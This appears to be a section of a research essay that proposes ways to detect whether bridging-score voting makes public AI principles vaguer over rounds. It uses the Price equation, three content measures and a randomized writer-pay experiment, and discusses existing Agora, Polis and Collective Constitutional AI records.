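Drift would be a fall in how much statements say, on average, over successive rounds of writing and voting. To detect it, researchers would need a baseline from before the writers had seen any scores, and later rounds on the same questions. Vague phrases on the current public list, such as "most worthwhile", are not enough to show that bridging scores made the principles vaguer, because the phrases may have been there from the start. Researchers would also need to know whether specific statements were losing or people were rewriting them more vaguely, because a better scoring formula would do little about vague editing.

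The average alone cannot separate these causes. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated populations of 1,000 singers whose songs became simpler over 20 generations. Each new singer learned from five older ones. In one simulation, singers with simple songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately. In another, learners picked their teachers at random but forgot some of what they heard. In the last, learners preferred singers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. Average complexity fell along almost the same curve in all three. Public principles could likewise become vaguer even while voters favour specific ones, if organizers make the winning statements less specific.

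### Separating selection from rewriting

The Price equation, which George Price derived around 1970 to describe natural selection, splits a change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Its application to bridging scores is new here, and nobody has tried it on real votes. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a form that suits statements well:

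change in average vagueness = sum of (q′ − q) × z + sum of q′ × (z′ − z)

Each sum runs over all the statements in the current round, and the symbols mean the following:

- z is a statement's vagueness, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it rules out nothing.
- q is the statement's share of the current round.
- q′ is the share of the next round that descends from it, either unchanged or as a rewritten version.
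- z′ is the average vagueness of those descendants.

The sum with q′ − q is the selection effect, and the sum with z′ − z is the rewriting effect. A statement's share of the next round depends on its selection weight, which is proportional to the number of descendants it leaves. Here is an example with three statements:

| Vagueness | Selection weight | Share of this round | Share of next round |
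|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Average vagueness rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the selection effect is 0.1. If people also rewrite every statement to be 0.05 vaguer, the rewriting effect is 0.05 and the total rise is 0.15.

Changes to successful statements affect the average more. If people made only the vaguest statement 0.05 vaguer, the rewriting effect would be 0.025, but if they made the same change only to the most specific statement, it would be about 0.008. The selection and rewriting effects can also cancel out. If experts made every statement 0.1 more precise, the average would stay at 0.5, and an organizer who looked only at the average would not notice that selection still favoured vague wording.

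In real consultations, organizers also merge statements and participants add new ones. Frank's definitions allow a descendant to have several ancestors, so a principle merged from two statements can count as half a descendant of each. A new statement has no ancestor and needs a separate term. Suppose a quarter of the next round is new, with an average vagueness of 0.45, and the rest averages 0.65 as in the example. The overall average is then 0.6. Selection adds 0.075 and rewriting adds 0.0375, while the new statements subtract 0.0125, for a total rise of 0.1.

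The equation is an identity, true of any data that fit its definitions, so critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank, who had used the word himself, replies that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal hidden relations. But the equation cannot predict the next round, when voters and writers may behave differently.

The equation also doesn't explain why some statements leave more descendants. *Price's equation made clear* warns that not every covariance, or statistical association, amounts to selection. A correlation between vagueness and the bridging score therefore counts as selection only if the score determines which statements survive. Other decisions can also produce a selection effect. If moderators delete precise statements because they are impractical, average vagueness rises even if voters don't care about vagueness. A researcher should therefore calculate the effect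 separately for moderation, the cut-off and merging.

The equation has been applied before to rules that people write or choose. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* (Zhong, Frey and Hilbert, 2022) used it to study communities in the video game Minecraft, whose administrators install small programs that enforce rules. The study tracked the rules of 14,859 communities for up to two years. Selection strongly favoured rules that give administrators more control, but other forces made those rules less common. The study excluded about 70,000 communities that did not last a month. A study of public principles should include early failures, because data on survivors alone cannot show what selection removed.

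*Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* is a closer parallel because it is about work that people copy and modify. It distinguishes bias in what people choose to copy from "biased reconstruction", in which people change what they copy in a consistent direction.

### Three measures of what a principle does

The equation needs a number for each statement, and no single number captures everything that can go wrong. Researchers could combine three.

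**Ambiguity** is the extent to which readers disagree about what a statement permits, which the DELTA score measures.

**The share of cases ruled out** measures content directly. Raters judge whether the statement forbids each case in a fixed set, and the share is the percentage of "yes" judgments. DELTA's raters already answer this question, so no extra ratings are needed. A truism scores near 0 no matter how raters interpret what it leaves unsaid, so this measure detects empty statements that DELTA can miss. As with content in general, a higher share isn't always better.

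**The response-choice test** measures whether a principle would make a difference in training:

1. Collect pairs of responses that the model gives to real requests.
2. Ask the comparing model several times which response in each pair is better, without giving it a principle, and record its usual choice.
3. Repeat this with the principle.
4. Count the pairs in which the usual choice changes.

Repeating the question matters because a model can answer it differently the second time, as Clifford and colleagues found. If researchers asked only once, even the phrase "most worthwhile" might seem to change many choices.

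The two rules about unwanted pregnancy show why researchers need all three measures. The bland rule is that the AI should speak with warmth and decency, and the ambiguous one is that it should put the rights of the most vulnerable person first. The ambiguity scores and shares below follow from the four cases used earlier, with equal numbers of raters from each group. The response choices are invented, on the assumption that the model never mocks anyone and that the comparing model treats the unborn child as the most vulnerable person.

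| Measure | Warmth rule (bland) | Rights rule (ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of cases ruled out | 50% | 50% |
| Choices changed in 100 pairs | 0 | 40 |

The rights rule forbids a good deal and changes many choices, but half the people who approved it wanted the opposite changes. Without the ambiguity score, the rule would still look excellent. The warmth rule would not affect this model, but without the response-choice test it would look both clear and demanding. The share of cases ruled out is needed to distinguish the warmth rule, which at least forbids mockery, from a truism that forbids nothing.

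The 50 percent figures are high because two of the four cases involve mockery. In a realistic set, the warmth rule would forbid a far smaller share. Researchers should draw the cases from requests people actually make and include enough questions the public disagrees on.

### An experiment with three kinds of pay

Even a careful record of drift would not show that the reward caused it. Writers might become vaguer because they grow tired, or because they have already proposed their most specific ideas. A randomized experiment could separate these explanations by paying writers in different ways:

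- Some receive a flat fee.
- Some receive a bonus that rises with the bridging score of their statement.
- Some receive the same bonus, but only if their statement rules out at least, say, 20 percent of a hidden set of cases.

Average pay should be the same in all three arms. Writers would propose rules on several contested questions, in random order, over five rounds. After each round, every writer would see how each opinion group voted on their statement and which statements were leading. Flat-fee writers might still try to climb a visible ranking, so another group could write without seeing any scores.

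In every arm, the half of the statements with the highest bridging scores would go on to the next round, so pay would affect only the writing. Each writer would then choose a surviving statement to revise, and the software would record the choice, linking each descendant to its ancestor as the Price equation requires. The difference in the rewriting effect between the score-paid and flat-fee arms would show how writers adapted to the bonus.

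The voters should be real people from opinion groups that the researchers fix in advance, so that a change in clustering cannot change the scores. A separate group of raters should judge the cases. Neither voters nor raters should know which arm a statement came from. Since DELTA scores are comparable only within one set-up, the raters should see statements from all rounds in a single shuffled batch.

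The experiment would have to be much larger than Agora, the study in which students wrote policies for predicted support. If Agora's 44 students were split evenly between its two groups, comparing them could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 175 writers in each group. It would take more if writers copied each other's style from a shared list of leading statements, so each group should consist of many small pools with separate lists.

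Ratings would be a major cost. Dong and colleagues paid each person $6 to apply two policies to 20 cases, so ten raters for one statement would cost about $30. Rating the opening and final statements of 540 writers on one question would then cost about $32,000. Ten raters may be enough to rank statements roughly. When Dong and colleagues used only ten of their 30 simulated raters and ten of the 20 cases, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.87 with the full ranking, but real people may vary more than simulated ones.

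The experiment could test every part of the worry if the researchers also included truisms among the statements, showed some voters a vaguer version of the same rule, and had organizers edit the winning statements.

| Part of the worry | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging scores reward empty agreement | The planted truisms finish near the top. | Voters reject or pass on them often enough to keep them off the final list. |
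| Vague wording wins more support | The vaguer version of a rule gains approval in the group that liked the original least. | The vaguer version gains nothing or loses votes. |
| Writers adapt | Rewriting adds more vagueness in the score-paid arm than in the flat-fee arm. | It adds the same amount or less. |
| Organizers adapt | Organizers who see the scores write vaguer principles than those who don't. | Their principles are equally specific. |
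| The principles do not guide a model | The score-paid arm's final list changes few response choices, and fewer than the flat-fee arm's. | It changes as many choices as the flat-fee list, and both change a good number. |

If the lists from every arm changed few choices, the principles would be useless, but paying by score would not be the reason. The cause might be how people write about AI, or how all three arms select statements.

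The arm that requires a minimum of content would show whether broad support depends on vagueness. If its statements scored nearly as well as those of the other writers paid by score, an organizer could require more content without losing much support. If they scored much lower, the vague statements had probably been hiding real disagreement. Ravi and colleagues similarly suggest that Agora give writers feedback on a statement's quality as well as its predicted support. They acknowledge that rewarding support alone may have pushed students away from specific proposals.

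### What existing records could show

Agora's records are the best starting point for studying how writers learn. Ravi and colleagues saved every version of every policy with its time, topic, experimental condition and an anonymous label for the student. They also have a specificity score for each version. They could check whether students who gained support by making a policy vaguer made the next version vaguer too, and whether students reversed changes that lost them support.

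This analysis should compare each student's versions with one another. Fewer than a fifth of the students in either group continued beyond 22 revisions, and those who did may have been the most determined to win. Average specificity could therefore fall because the other students stopped revising, even if no student's statements became vaguer.

Polis data cover real votes on a wider range of subjects. According to The Computational Democracy Project, an export contains the text and author of each statement and a complete vote history with times. *Data exports from "open data" Polis conversations* lists conversations that anyone can download, including ones on Uber, Bowling Green and Seattle's minimum wage. A researcher could use these exports to reconstruct which statements were leading when someone wrote a new one, and which statements the writer had already voted on. If writers imitate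 leading statements that are vague, those who had voted on more of them should write more vaguely.

Polis has changed how often it shows popular statements, which provides a rough natural experiment. If people learn to be vague from seeing popular statements, vagueness should have risen faster within conversations held when Polis was more likely to show those statements than within conversations held when it was equally likely to show any statement. Topics and participants also differed between these periods, so a researcher would need many conversations on similar topics.

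The exports don't record which statement inspired another, so a researcher would have to guess the connection from similar wording and earlier votes. The official files also lack the marks that identify organizers' seed statements, according to *valency_anndata.datasets.aufstehen*, the documentation for data from a German conversation with more than 33,000 participants. The people who prepared that data set retrieved the marks separately. Without these marks, an analyst could mistake the organizers' opening statements for the participants' baseline.

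Using the data and code that Huang and colleagues released for Collective Constitutional AI, a researcher could measure how vagueness changed between the vote and the finished list by rating the accepted statements, the rejected statements and the final principles. Suppose average vagueness were 0.50 among all 275 statements, 0.53 among those above the cut-off and 0.60 in the final principles. Selection by the score would then account for 0.03 of the rise, and later editing for 0.07. Some of the editing effect could itself be selection, because when organizers merge five near-identical statements, that idea goes from five entries on the list to one.

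The votes could also show whether participants chose "pass" on truisms, a question Huang and colleagues did not analyse. Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) marks the principles that overlap between the public list and the company's own. Each overlap gives two wordings of a similar idea to compare, only one of which was selected using a bridging score. But the project held only one vote, so its records cannot show drift over successive rounds.

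### Length, topic and translation

A longer statement has room for more conditions, so a change in length can look like a change in content. Polis caps the length of statements, while organizers can write principles of any length. Researchers could compare statements of similar length, but they should also report the unadjusted result, because cutting details to win votes is one way statements can become vaguer.

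Changes of topic make drift harder to measure. Average specificity would fall if a conversation merely moved from wages to manners, because rules about manners seldom contain figures. If writers moved to easier topics, ambiguity would fall even as the list covered less of the original dispute. Measuring every round against the same divisive cases would reveal that loss of coverage.

Translation can add or remove ambiguity. A translator may have to choose one meaning of a word that was ambiguous in Chinese or German, or may turn a precise legal term into a loose English one. Raters who speak the original language could judge a sample of the statements to check how much translation changed them.

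### When content becomes the target

Goodhart's law applies to measures of content too. If writers must rule out a minimum share of cases to earn a bonus, they can add prohibitions that nobody disputes. "The AI should be fair when it discusses abortion, and must never insult, threaten or spy on the user" forbids many more responses than the original, but doesn't settle whether the AI may give a verdict. To prevent this, researchers could count only cases in which the opinion groups want different responses. Writers would then have to take a position on a disputed question, and the bridging score would show whether both groups accepted it.

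The response-choice test has a different weakness, because a principle such as "Choose the shorter response" could change a large share of choices without reflecting anything the public cares about. To check for this, researchers could show people from each opinion group the pairs of responses where a principle changed the choice, and ask which response they prefer.

Writers could also game simulated raters, since people may disagree about the meaning of a phrase that a language model always interprets the same way. Dong and colleagues do not claim that DELTA would withstand rules designed to fool it. Human raters should therefore check some of the statements, especially those that barely pass the minimum.

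Researchers can also make gaming easier to detect. They could use new cases in every round, so that writers cannot tailor a rule to cases they have already seen. They could base the bonus on the share of cases ruled out and keep the response-choice test secret. If that share rose each round while the principles changed no more choices than before, writers would probably be learning to satisfy the measure without giving the model more guidance.
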